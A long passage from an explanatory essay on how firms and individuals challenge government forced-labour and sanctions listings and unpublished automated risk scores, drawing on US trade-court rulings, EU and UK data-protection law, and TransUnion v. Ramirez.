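Even a reviewer who never tires or defers to the flag can't use facts that aren't in the file. Of the 100 foundries with Tarvena's recorded features, 40 use Xinjiang metal and 60 don't, but all 100 files look the same, so the reviewer must either drop all of them or keep all of them. The furnace logs that would distinguish them are in the foundries' own offices.

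## Challenging an official listing: reasons, evidence and burden of proof

Unlike Tarvena, a firm on a government list can identify the agency that made the decision and has a procedure for asking it to reconsider. These procedures matter beyond the listed firms because screening software copies official lists. If an agency lists the wrong firm, or keeps a firm on the list after the reason has gone, every bank and importer that loads the list will flag that firm. Their analysts won't catch the mistake because they check only whether the payee is the party on the list.

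Copying can also add errors. In June 2026 a commercial screening service, checking suppliers for clean-energy tax credits, reported on Camel Group, a Chinese maker of car batteries. Camel Group is on the Entity List under the Xinjiang import law, which has nothing to do with those tax credits, and the service had taken that entry from OpenSanctions' copy of the list. Its report also marked Camel Group as listed by the US Treasury, the Commerce Department and the Pentagon. The entries behind those three marks belonged to L.Y.P. Group, Yusha Group and Costar Group, whose names share little with Camel Group's beyond words such as "Group" and "Co."

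Three cases in the US Court of International Trade in New York, including one brought by Camel Group, show what a challenge needs. Officials made the decisions using documents, an informant and a site visit, and none of the cases depended on AI scoring. The judges considered only whether the officials had followed the law.

### Ninestar: reasons that came after the lawsuit

Ninestar makes laser printers, chips and toner cartridges in Zhuhai, in southern China. In June 2023 the Forced Labor Enforcement Task Force, a group of seven US government agencies, added the company and eight subsidiaries to the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act's Entity List. The published notice accused them of working with Xinjiang's government to recruit or receive forced labour or members of persecuted groups, in words taken almost entirely from the act. The import ban took effect immediately. Ninestar could have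 asked the task force to remove it from the list, but it didn't know which workers, factory or year the accusation concerned, and in August it sued instead.

The reasons came out through the lawsuit. In October the government filed a public version of its record, which showed that its case rested on an unnamed informant, Chinese government papers, Ninestar's own documents and press reports. Ninestar's lawyers could read more than their client could, but the government blacked out some passages even for them, so only the judge read the full record.

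In *Ninestar Corporation v. United States of America*, Judge Gary Katzmann (2024) refused to suspend the listing while the case continued. He wrote that reciting a statute without explanation "plainly fails" the usual legal test, but he thought the October filing had probably supplied the missing explanation. He also excused Ninestar from asking for removal first, because a firm cannot rebut reasons that it has to guess. He added that future litigants should normally apply for removal before they sue, and that the task force "would do well" to explain itself sooner.

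The parties also disagreed about how much proof a listing needs. Ninestar argued for the usual standard in American administrative cases, under which the accusation must be more likely true than not. Katzmann held that "reasonable cause" to believe it was enough. Congress had set no standard for listings, so he looked to the older law on forced labour. Under that law, CBP needs only reasonable suspicion to issue a withhold release order, which tells ports to hold a producer's goods. In late 2023 CBP was enforcing 51 such orders and only eight formal findings, which require stronger evidence. If a listing under the new act had required more proof than a withhold release order, the old law would have been easier to use, although Congress had passed the new one to strengthen enforcement. Katzmann also reasoned that an agency with no access to factories in Xinjiang cannot rule out every innocent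 explanation.

Ninestar could not see the most important evidence. The act covers firms that are currently working with Xinjiang's government, and the informant's redacted account was the only evidence that described conduct after the act had passed. Katzmann read the account and found it sufficient for the time being, but expressed no view on how much weight it deserved.

Katzmann was also not convinced that Ninestar needed emergency relief. Two trade associations had advised businesses to distance themselves from Ninestar, and one of them later declined to renew a certificate that the printer trade values. A third moved to expel the company but warned against treating affiliates such as Lexmark as guilty by association. Katzmann reasoned that any listed firm would suffer such losses, so treating them as grounds for relief would suspend every listing. That is a fair reading of what Congress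 wanted, but it is hard on a firm that later proves its innocence, because the firm generally can't sue the government for lost sales.

The ruling decided only the request for interim relief, but two and a half years later the same court was still citing it as the authority on how much proof a listing needs.

### Kingtom: a finding without public reasons

Kingtom makes aluminium extrusions in the Dominican Republic. Customs officers visited its factory in 2021 during an inquiry into suspected duty evasion, and CBP then opened a forced-labour investigation. In December 2024, CBP published a formal finding against the company. According to LexBlog, this was the first time CBP had issued a finding without a prior withhold release order.

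The finding stated that CBP had "sufficient information" that Kingtom used convict, forced or indentured labour in a Dominican factory, but did not describe any worker, practice or date. The government gave the court its full evidence under seal and filed a heavily redacted record for the public. In the most informative public memorandum, staff listed the kinds of sources they had consulted, such as news organisations and civil society groups, and concluded that there was probable cause.

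Judge Timothy Reif (2025), in *Kingtom Aluminio S.R.L. v. United States*, compared these papers with the memorandum in Ninestar's case. That memorandum described who moved the workers, under what kind of programme and to which factories, so a reader could connect the facts with the accusation. Kingtom's papers contained only the conclusion. In September 2025 Reif vacated the finding, cancelling its legal effect, and gave CBP 90 days to explain or reconsider it.

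The government asked Reif to reinstate the finding in the meantime. In a second *Kingtom Aluminio S.R.L. v. United States* ruling, issued in December 2025, he admitted confusing two documents but called the mistake harmless. He wrote that cancellation is the default remedy for an unlawful decision and that the government's lawyers had not argued against it in time. The sealed evidence did not change the outcome because the fault lay in what CBP had told the public.

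Neither ruling decided whether Kingtom used forced labour. The sealed record may contain good evidence that it did, in which case the ruling let goods made with forced labour into the United States while CBP wrote a better explanation. A little detail would have been enough to avoid this. If CBP had written, for example, that supervisors kept migrant workers' passports in 2023, Kingtom could have answered with its records or let the workers answer. It could not usefully respond to the statement that CBP had "sufficient information".

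### Camel Group: three years to a partial answer

Camel Group's listing began with a July 2017 post on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service. In it, Toksun County, in Xinjiang, named the company as one of several that had received workers at a "handover ceremony". The workers came from Kashgar and Hotan, two areas with Uyghur majorities, under a three-year labour transfer plan.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
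| July 2017 | Toksun County posts the notice |
| February 2022 | Researchers at Sheffield Hallam University, in England, cite it in a report |
| 2 August 2023 | The task force puts Camel Group on the Entity List |
| 7 November 2023 | Camel Group asks for removal |
| 9 July 2024 | The task force tells the company that it will stay on the list |
| 15 January 2025 | Camel Group sues |
| 9 September 2025 | The court refuses to open more of the confidential record |
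| 14 May 2026 | The judge hears oral argument |
| 14 August 2026 | The court sends the refusal back to the task force but leaves the firm listed |
| 28 September 2026 | The task force's new decision is due |

The listing notice did not mention the WeChat post. The task force disclosed it later, so Camel Group, unlike Ninestar, had something specific to answer. It submitted employee lists, affidavits and corporate records, denied ever taking part in a transfer programme, and argued that the programme at issue had ended in 2019 anyway. The task force replied that public information from 2023 and 2024 showed that the county was still running transfer schemes and that the company was attending county-sponsored recruitment events.

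In *Camel Group Co., Ltd. v. United States of America*, Judge Lisa Wang (2026) was the first to review a refusal to remove a firm from the list. Both sides had muddled the question of proof. The government's lawyers sometimes argued that Camel Group had to show there was no longer reasonable cause to suspect it, and sometimes that the task force had to show there was. Camel Group argued that the act sets a higher standard after listing. Wang agreed, but applied that standard to Camel Group. She held that the government must prove its case when it lists a firm, but that a listed firm seeking removal is asking to change the existing state of affairs. The firm must therefore prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that it does not meet the criteria, or no longer does.

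Because the task force had not been clear about this, Wang told it to decide again but left its refusal in place. Katzmann had called that arrangement rare, and Reif had treated cancellation as the default, but Wang thought that cancelling would disrupt Congress's efforts against forced labour. Camel Group gained little from the order, because a firm that could not dispel a reasonable suspicion is unlikely to have proved its innocence to a higher standard. No public account of the September decision has come to light.

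Camel Group lost on most of its other arguments. The company argued that the act covers only firms that move workers out of Xinjiang, and that its own recruitment took place inside the region. Wang reasoned that because the clause has no comma before "out of", those words limit only part of it, so the act also covers firms that help the regional government recruit forced labour within Xinjiang. She also held that foreign trade is not a constitutional right, which left the company with little basis for a due process claim. Camel Group complained that a government adviser on its removal request had earlier produced evidence against it, but she found this speculative.

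Two of Wang's rulings matter to any firm that contests a flag piece by piece. CBP had released several shipments from a subsidiary, Camel Energy, and had told it by email that its documents supported the claim that a shipment "was not manufactured with forced labor". Officials later added a note to the file saying they had examined only whether the act applied, not whether forced labour was used. Wang accepted that the release of a shipment does not clear the company. She also let the task force rely on evidence it had not used for the original listing. A firm can therefore answer the accusation it received and still stay on the list because of a different one.

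The company could not see some of the evidence. According to Trade Law Daily, the government argued that disclosing the redacted material would harm enforcement, and that confidential disclosure was enough. But a lawyer who is not allowed to show a document to the client cannot ask the client to check its details, such as whether a factory was open in a given year.

### Easier to enter the list than to leave it

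The three rulings, with the rules around them, assign the burden of proof as follows.

| Decision | Who must prove the case | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Put a firm on the Entity List | Task force | Reasonable cause to believe |
| Take the firm off | The firm | Clear and convincing evidence |
| Admit one shipment from a listed firm | Importer | Clear and convincing evidence |
| Issue a withhold release order | CBP | Reasonable suspicion |
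| Issue a formal finding | CBP | Probable cause |
| Admit goods covered by a finding | Importer | "Satisfactory" evidence |

Wang defends the high removal standard mainly on grounds of consistency. An importer needs clear and convincing evidence to bring in a single box of a listed firm's batteries. If the firm could leave the list on weaker evidence, clearing all its future shipments would be easier than clearing one.

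She could also have argued from probability. Courts do not attach percentages to these standards, but suppose that reasonable cause means at least a 30 percent chance that the accusation is true, and that clear and convincing proof of innocence means at least a 75 percent chance that it is false. The task force can then list a firm whose chance of guilt is 30 percent or more, and must remove it when the chance falls to 25 percent or less. If a firm had only to show that it was more likely innocent than guilty, one with a 40 percent chance of guilt could win removal and lawfully be listed again the next day. On these figures, the two standards fit together fairly well, and the gap between them is much smaller than their names suggest.

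Supporters can add that the firm has the payroll, the contracts and the workers, while American officials can't visit. If the firm really is using coerced workers, they endure another month of coercion for each month the listing is delayed.

One objection to such a list is that it may include many innocent firms. If 100 listed firms each have a 40 percent chance of guilt, about 60 would be innocent. To get off the list, a firm must bring its chance of guilt down from 40 to 25 percent, which means that its evidence must be twice as likely to come from an innocent firm as from a guilty one. A payroll that an independent auditor can check against interviews might easily be that strong. But affidavits and employee lists don't help a firm's case if a guilty firm could produce the same ones, no matter how many it submits. The difficulty of producing evidence that a guilty firm could not is a much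 greater obstacle than the wording of the standard, and it is worst inside Xinjiang, where workers cannot speak freely.

Critics can also question the reasonable cause standard, which Katzmann took from the withhold release order. Under the older law, that order is the second of three steps. It follows an officer's investigation, and CBP may later publish a finding on stronger evidence. The Entity List has only one step, so evidence that would justify an interim order under the older law is enough to keep a firm out for years. But withhold release orders aren't always temporary, and some of those in force in 2023 dated from 1991.

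The low standard of proof is most harmful when people forget how low it is. A purchasing manager who sees "listed" on a screen may take it as proof that the firm used forced labour, when the law required only reasonable cause to believe that it met one of the listing criteria. A client that keeps buying from listed firms risks having its goods stopped, so it has good reason to comply with the list. It has much less reason to treat a listing as evidence against the listed firm's customers, owners or directors.

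### Who may answer when CBP stops a shipment

A firm that is not on any list usually encounters CBP when a shipment is stopped, and the importer of record is the one who responds. In June 2026 CBP published guidance on all its forced-labour powers, with charts of each procedure and sample notices. Green Worldwide's *CBP Releases New Forced Labor Enforcement Guidance for Importers* (2026), a summary by a freight company, compares the deadlines.

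| Why CBP stopped the goods | What it does with them | Time to respond | Extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected link to Xinjiang or a listed firm | Detains or excludes | 30 days | Up to two, totalling 90 days |
| Established link to Xinjiang or a listed firm | Excludes | 180 days | None |
| North Korean workers | Excludes | 180 days | None |
| Withhold release order | Detains | 3 months | None |
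| Formal finding | Seizes | 30 days | None |

The shortest deadline, 30 days, applies where CBP is least sure. Suppose it detains Tarvena's pump housings over the suspected link to the Xinjiang smelter. The Ohio company forwards the notice after three days. Tarvena finds its casting records within a week and asks the metal trader for the rest, and the trader takes ten days to get mill certificates from a smelter in Norway. That leaves ten days to translate the documents and assemble the file, provided everyone in the chain has answered promptly. Only the importer can ask for more time, and it must do so before the 30 days run out. CBP may refuse. In the meantime, according to Green Worldwide, CBP may require a bond worth three times the value of the goods.

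McAllister and colleagues report that CBP also wants documents to be searchable, indexed, translated and free of duplicates, and that in an exception request a gap for even one supplier can undermine the whole submission. Members of a voluntary customs security programme get their cases reviewed first. This favours large importers, which can afford to join and to keep files ready for every product. Troutman observes that few attempts to rebut the presumption succeed.

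A listing can also affect an importer that is not on the list. Camel Energy, the battery company's Michigan subsidiary, is suing over two shipments that CBP excluded on suspicion of forced labour, according to Mondaq's *CBP Faces Legal Challenge Over Exclusion of Camel Energy's Battery Imports*. It argues that it is not listed and that its batteries involve no forced labour. Camel Energy can bring the case because it is an importer, but a foundry in its parent's supply chain would have to rely on Camel Energy winning.

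### What producers and workers can do

A producer that CBP names in a withhold release order or a finding may itself petition to change the import ban, according to HSToday's *CBP Releases New Guide to Address Forced Labor Concerns*. CBP issued its first guide to changing these bans in June 2025.

Crowell's *CBP Issues First Comprehensive Guide to Modifying a Withhold Release Order (WRO)* (2025), a law firm's summary, sets out what a petition should contain. The company first looks for signs of forced labour, ideally with an independent auditor who arrives unannounced and interviews a representative sample of workers, including migrants and day labourers. It then writes a plan that gives each problem a remedy, a deadline and a responsible person. Remedies may include compensation, better housing or a confidential way for workers to complain. Finally, the company changes its management controls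 to prevent further abuse. CBP warns that no single audit can establish workplace conditions.

The method can work. McAllister and colleagues report that CBP modified a palm oil ban in the first half of 2026 after deciding that the company had dealt with the problems. In the terms of the previous section, though, this is mainly recourse, since the company gets a better decision by changing its conduct. The guide is better suited to a plantation that held workers' passports and has returned them than to a company that never held any, which has no abuse to correct and must use the audit to show that there was none. Kingtom instead challenged the finding in court.

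The guide describes workers as people for auditors to interview and companies to compensate, but offers them no petition of their own. Workers can start a case, since CBP accepts reports of forced labour from any person or organisation through a web portal. But CBP advertises no similar form for workers who think a ban is mistaken or expect to lose their jobs because of one. Employers could easily abuse such a form by making their staff fill it in, but investigators could still learn something from the replies, especially if workers' own organisations collected them away from the factory.

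### Sanctions lists: Treasury, the United Nations and the EU

Financial sanctions have a longer history of removal requests. Tarvina, the sanctioned trading company that banks might confuse with Tarvena, can petition OFAC for removal on the ground that the listing never had a sufficient basis or that circumstances have changed. It can also offer changes, such as removing a director or selling a shareholding. OFAC, which imposed the listing, also decides whether to lift it. It may send questions and may grant or refuse a meeting. It gives its decision in writing, but no rule sets a deadline.

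American courts review OFAC's decisions only lightly. They ask whether OFAC had "reason to believe" that the party met the criteria for listing, and OFAC can show a judge classified evidence that the party never sees. OFAC may also give its reasons late. Katzmann cites a 2021 case about a shipbroker in which the published notice only repeated an executive order. The court did not require the government to hand over its file at once, partly because officials later gave more specific reasons when the company asked for reconsideration. Katzmann thought asking for reconsideration was a better way to learn the reasons than suing.

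The United Nations keeps a list of people and groups associated with ISIL (Islamic State) and Al-Qaida, and every member state must freeze their assets. Since 2010 an independent Ombudsperson has examined requests for removal. The Ombudsperson spends several months gathering information from governments, then puts the case to the petitioner, hears their response and reports to the Security Council committee that runs the list. The test is whether there is enough information today to provide a reasonable and credible basis for the listing. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off unless every committee member agrees to keep it or one of them refers the matter to the full Security Council.

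In the Ombudsperson's first decade, roughly three in four of the petitions that reached a decision ended in removal. This share is not the list's error rate, because the Ombudsperson assesses whether a listing is justified now, and some successful petitioners had rightly been listed but had since cut their ties. People with a hopeless case may also never apply. Still, a committee of governments had left all those names in place until an independent reviewer asked for the reasons. The Ombudsperson covers only this one list, and governments can withhold secret information from the office.

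European courts went furthest in the case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman. The United States and the UN listed him in October 2001 as a suspected supporter of Al-Qaida, and the EU froze his assets because the UN had listed him. Nobody told him what the evidence was. In *Kadi* (2008), the EU's Court of Justice held that European authorities must respect fundamental rights even when they carry out a Security Council decision, so they had to give Kadi the reasons and a chance to answer. As in Wang, the court did not lift the measure immediately. It kept the freeze in place for up to three months so that officials could repair the procedure.

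Officials then sent Kadi the UN committee's short summary of reasons, received his comments and kept him on the list. In a second judgment, in 2013, the court held that the authority must show that at least one of its reasons is specific and rests on solid facts. The listed person does not have to prove the reasons false. If security prevents the authority from disclosing evidence, the judges may look at it themselves but must take into account that the person could not respond to it. Kadi had given detailed replies to the accusations. The court found one reason too vague and no evidence to support the others, so the listing was annulled.

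The judges in the Kadi and Camel Group cases put the burden of proof on opposite sides. In Luxembourg, the authority had to support its accusation once Kadi had answered it, whereas in New York, Camel Group had to disprove the accusation once the task force had listed the company. One reason is that European law treated the freeze on Kadi's assets as an interference with his rights, including his right to property, while Judge Wang held that nobody has a constitutional right to import.

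Kadi's history shows how much the procedure can matter. In March 2012 an American court upheld his Treasury listing under the "reason to believe" test. That October the UN removed him from its list after the Ombudsperson's review. The EU's court cleared him in 2013, and the Treasury removed him from its list in 2014. The American judge saw a larger file, including classified material, so the courts may have ruled differently because they had different evidence. Even so, a bank screening his name in 2013 would have found a match on the American list but not on the UN's.

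### After the name comes off

Removal from an official list helps a firm only if its clients notice it. Katzmann reasoned that Ninestar's damaged reputation could be repaired because he saw little reason to doubt that customers would treat a reversal as clearing the firm. Some would, but the Finsbury Park Mosque's outdated terrorism label stayed in a commercial database for years. A client that downloads the official list every night will drop a removed name within a day. If a client relies on a vendor's profile instead, the old listing may remain there as history, next to press articles about it, and the software may count both towards the firm's score.

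## Challenging an unpublished score: notice, standing and the law on automated decisions

Camel Group was able to spend three years contesting its listing because the US government had published it. A vendor's profile or a customs agency's risk score usually stays with the people who made it or paid for it. Before anybody weighs the evidence, a target therefore needs notice, which means learning that a flag exists, who raised it and what it alleges, and standing, which means that the law allows it to bring the complaint.

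People who aren't told they have been targeted may be unable to prove standing. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged an American law on the secret surveillance of foreigners, because they often spoke to people it might cover. They couldn't prove that the government had intercepted any of their calls, and the Supreme Court held that they had no standing. The European Court of Human Rights has been more generous, and in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) it let an editor challenge Russia's phone-tapping system without proof that anybody had tapped his phone.

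Tarvena's managers know only that the Ohio company's order went elsewhere. If they sued over a risk score, they would have to guess which vendor had produced it, and a judge could dismiss the case before the vendor had to disclose its files.

A target that learns of its score still needs a legal right to contest it. Some laws protect people but not firms, and some protect only residents. Some cover the client's decision but not the vendor's score, and some no longer apply once a person has looked at the case.

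### People, firms and foreigners under the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain safeguards. The article also largely forbids automated decisions based on ethnicity, religion or other sensitive data.

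The GDPR protects people whatever their nationality and wherever they live, if the organisation handling their data has an establishment in the EU and uses the data in the course of its work there. OpenSanctions is a German company, so a Turkish director or a Uyghur engineer in Shanghai who appears in its data has the same rights against it as somebody in Berlin. An organisation with no establishment in the EU generally has to follow the regulation only for people who are in the EU, so the Ohio company has no obligations to Tarvena's director under it.

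But firms have no rights under the GDPR. In a related field, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has recognised a narrow exception for companies whose official name identifies a person. The Uyghur family's fabric shop in Istanbul might benefit if it trades under the family's surname, but Tarvena would not. Tarvena's director could ask a European vendor what it holds about her, and the answer might mention the foundry, but she could not use Article 22 to contest the foundry's score.

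### SCHUFA: when a score counts as a decision

SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. According to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving a negative report from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her its data on her and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but said the inputs and their weights were a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information, and that its clients made the decisions.

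Under SCHUFA's interpretation, the woman could not get an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA had decided nothing and the lender could not explain a score that another company had calculated. The judges called this a gap in legal protection. They held that calculating a score is a decision when the client "draws strongly" on it in choosing whether to deal with the person. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Software alone had produced the score, so the rule applied even though a separate company acted on it.

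Sanctions screening often involves the same three parties. Suppose a vendor marks 100 applicants for bank accounts as high risk. One bank refuses 97 of them, while analysts at another bank read each file and refuse 10. Under the ruling, the vendor's score is probably a decision about the first bank's applicants but not about the second's. An applicant who wants to rely on the ruling therefore needs to know how often the bank follows the score, which only the bank knows.

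Compliance work may fall outside the ruling for two reasons. First, some vendors employ researchers who read the news and write profiles themselves, and such a profile is not solely automated, even if a bank follows it without question. Second, lawmakers can authorise automated decisions. The GDPR's preamble mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as a purpose for which they may do so, and a government could make a similar case for sanctions.

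### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the person may learn

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) deals with how much a scoring company must explain. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a contract that would have cost €10 a month, because Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her credit automatically and found it too weak. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data. It also sent her information indicating that her credit was very good.

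An Austrian court had already ruled that this was not enough. Another court, which had to enforce the ruling, appointed an expert, who thought the company should disclose her data, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the company was telling the truth.

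The CJEU required something simpler, an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied, clear enough for the woman to understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a formula alone nor a description of every step would meet this standard, because few people could understand them. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result. They said the right to an explanation exists mainly so that people can contest decisions, which they can't do without knowing the grounds.

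The suggested explanation is a counterfactual, which Huang and Grote distrust. A vendor could truthfully tell Tarvena's director that five more years in business would have lowered her score, without mentioning that it had confused her with a shareholder in Tarvina. Another part of the same article is more useful for that sort of mistake, because it entitles people to a copy of the data about them. The false shareholding would appear there, and she could then demand a correction.

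The judgment also weakens the trade-secret defence. Austrian law had generally refused access that would reveal a business secret, but the CJEU held that a country may not decide this in advance. A company that pleads secrecy, such as a vendor protecting its matching rules, must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

None of this helps a person who does not know that a score exists. Companies that get data about a person from other sources generally have to tell that person, but they may rely on a public notice when writing to everyone would take disproportionate effort. A vendor with millions of profiles can argue that it would. People can also ask any company whether it holds data about them, which works well for someone who suspects a particular vendor, but someone whose bank closed an account without giving a reason might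 have to write to dozens of companies.

The European Commission also proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Liberties, a European civil-rights group, warns that one change would make it harder for people to access the data companies hold about them, which is their main substitute for notice. Another would reword Article 22 to make clear that a company may automate a decision that a contract requires even if a person could have made it. As of early December 2026, none of this is law. National governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but still have to agree a text with the European Parliament.

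### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act reaches further than the GDPR in one respect, because it still applies when a person makes the decision with the software's help. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for businesses, someone significantly affected by such a decision can ask the vendor's client to explain the part the AI system played and the main elements of the decision. The vendor doesn't have this duty, so a bank would need enough information from its vendor to answer. The article gives no right to have the decision reversed.

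The right covers only the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the act, except those concerning critical infrastructure. The list includes software that rates people's creditworthiness, filters job applicants or assesses the risk posed by somebody who wants to enter the EU. It does not include sanctions screening, supplier scores or cargo targeting, and the entry on credit excludes software for detecting financial fraud. According to the act's preamble, administrative systems used by customs and tax authorities should not count as high-risk law-enforcement tools. People outside the EU are not covered either. Tarvena meets almost none of these conditions.

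The part of the omnibus package that concerns AI did become law in July 2026. It left Article 86 of the AI Act unchanged but postponed the rules on the listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The act's general starting date stayed at 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Article 86 has therefore formally applied since August, but the provisions that define a high-risk system do not apply yet, so a person who invoked it now would probably fail.

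Even after December 2027, the act will cover older systems only once their design changes significantly, except for those meant for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. A bank that buys credit-scoring software in 2027 and leaves it unchanged may never have to explain a refusal under Article 86. The postponement also delays clients' duty to tell people when they use a listed high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force*.

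### A right for bank customers from 2027

The EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from 10 July 2027, will give European bank customers a more direct right, according to Nonnemann's *How the EU's new AML regulation will change personal data processing*. The European Union's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024) lets banks base decisions on automated processes, including AI, under three conditions. The systems may use only data the bank gathered through its customer checks. A person must meaningfully review any decision to accept or refuse a customer, keep or end the relationship, carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, or tighten or relax the checks. The customer may obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it.

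This provision is unusual because it combines human review with a right to challenge, whereas the right under the GDPR no longer applies once a human has had a real say in the decision. The same article also addresses old and doubtful allegations by requiring banks that process data on crimes to be able to distinguish allegations, investigations, proceedings and convictions. Such a rule might have helped people in the position of the Finsbury Park Mosque's trustees.

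The clause, however, excludes suspicious activity reports, which banks must keep secret from the customer. Stopping a payment on an existing account is not clearly one of the decisions that need human review. The word "customer" normally includes companies in this regulation, but the article is about personal data, so a firm's right to challenge is uncertain. Tarvena is not a customer in any case. If a pump maker in Hamburg tried to pay Tarvena and the pump maker's German bank wrongly refused the transfer, the pump maker might be able to challenge the refusal, but Tarvena would have to ask it to do so.

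### Britain's 2025 act

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and then loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection provisions took effect in February 2026, replaced Article 22 with four new articles. A company may now make a significant decision entirely by software on most lawful grounds, and no longer needs a contract, a specific law or explicit consent. But it must tell the person about the decision and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result. The old restrictions still apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion or health.

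The change leaves the right to contest a decision in place, so it matters less than it may seem for somebody whom software has wrongly flagged. The right still covers only living people, not firms, and extends to foreigners whose data a British company uses. It still does not apply when a person is meaningfully involved in the decision. Under the act, companies must consider how far profiling shaped the decision when they judge whether the involvement was meaningful, so an analyst who approves every high score in ten seconds should not count. Ministers can define meaningful involvement further by regulation.

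British law is less clear about vendors' scores. The CJEU decided SCHUFA after Brexit, so British judges may consider it but do not have to follow it. A bank can also withhold information where telling the customer would be likely to harm the prevention of crime. But since June 2026, organisations, including vendors, have had to give people a way to complain about how their data is handled, and to acknowledge each complaint within 30 days. A person can complain without showing that anybody has made a decision.

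### Ramirez and the flags that nobody sent

Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California in 2011. According to SCOTUSblog, the dealership ran a credit check that wrongly suggested he was on a list of suspected terrorists that American companies may not do business with. The dealer would not sell to him, so his wife bought the car. He cancelled a trip to Mexico and consulted a lawyer.

The alert came from an extra service that the credit agency TransUnion sold to businesses. The software compared only first and last names with OFAC's list (Constitutional Law Reporter, 2021). It ignored birth dates, which credit files normally contain and which would rule out most namesakes with almost no extra work.

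Ramirez sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act for himself and 8,184 other people with such alerts in their files. According to Midpage's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, he complained that TransUnion had not taken reasonable care to be accurate, that it left the alert out of the copy of his file he requested, and that its separate letter about the alert lacked the legally required summary of his rights. The last two complaints are about notice, since the letters gave him incomplete information about the flag and how to dispute it.

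A jury found for the whole class. An appeal court reduced the award to about $40 million, according to Crowell's *U.S. Supreme Court Reverses Class Action Award Against TransUnion* (2021), or roughly $4,900 a person. In June 2021 the Supreme Court reversed the award by five votes to four.

| Group | Complaint | Could they sue for damages in federal court? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion sent to a business | Careless matching | Yes |
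| 6,332 people whose alerts stayed in TransUnion's files | Careless matching | No |
| Ramirez himself | Defective letters | Yes |
| The other 8,184 people | Defective letters | No |

Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that breaking a law does not by itself give anyone the right to sue in federal court. The plaintiff must have suffered a concrete harm of a kind that courts have traditionally recognised. He thought a false terrorism alert resembled defamation, which requires that somebody else receive the statement. He compared an alert in an internal file to an insulting letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer.

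The plaintiffs replied that the 6,332 had faced a serious risk, because TransUnion could have sent their reports to a business at any time. Kavanaugh answered that a risk of future harm may justify a court order to prevent it, but not damages if the harm never came. The plaintiffs also had not shown that the 6,332 even knew about their alerts. If they won, he wrote, many would first learn of their injury when they received the cheque. Nobody except Ramirez had shown that the defective letters harmed them, or even that they had opened them.

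Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, joined by the Court's three liberals. He called TransUnion's behaviour "exactly the sort of thing that has long merited legal redress" (Barker, 2021, *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion*). In his view, Congress had given each person a private right to a carefully prepared file, and the violation of a private right had always been enough for standing. He also noted that state courts do not have to follow the federal rule on standing, so some claims could move there.

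The majority's argument is fairly persuasive about harm, since a flag does not hurt the target until a client acts on it, but it is less persuasive about incentives. TransUnion used the same careless method for all 8,185 people, yet only those who happened to apply for credit in a seven-month period could sue. A company that expects to pay for less than a quarter of its mistakes has less reason to add a birth-date check. Under the ruling, the target cannot claim damages before a client sees the flag, and may not find out afterwards why the client refused to deal with them.

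### The American dispute process and its edges

The Fair Credit Reporting Act solves much of the notice problem where it applies. A business that refuses someone credit because of a consumer report must tell the person and name the agency that supplied it. The person can then get a free copy of the file and dispute an entry. The agency generally has 30 days to investigate and must delete anything it cannot verify. If the dispute is not resolved, the person can add a short statement to the file. The act protects individuals regardless of citizenship, but not companies.

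A federal appeal court had already decided that sanctions alerts in credit reports fall under the act. In *Cortez v. Trans Union* (2010), a car dealer's credit check matched Sandra Cortez with Sandra Cortes Quintero, a Colombian on OFAC's list who was 27 years younger. TransUnion argued that the alert was not part of her file because another company kept the data. The court disagreed, so TransUnion had to let her see the alert and dispute it.

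It is less clear whether a separate compliance database falls under the act, because the definition of a consumer report depends on use. A consumer report is information about a person that the seller expects clients to use, or that clients do use, to decide on credit, insurance, employment or certain other personal dealings. If a bank refuses someone a personal account because of a terrorism label in a vendor's database, that looks like such a decision. But vendors commonly state in their contracts that their compliance products are not consumer reports and that clients may not use them for those purposes. A disclaimer does not settle the matter if the vendor knows that clients ignore it, but the person refused would have to find out which database the bank used and then prove that the vendor knew.

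The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a rule in December 2024 that would have brought more data brokers under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, but withdrew it in May 2025. The act's coverage therefore remains uncertain, which favours vendors. A namesake flagged through TransUnion has a statutory deadline and a right to deletion, but one flagged through a stand-alone database may have only the vendor's complaints address.

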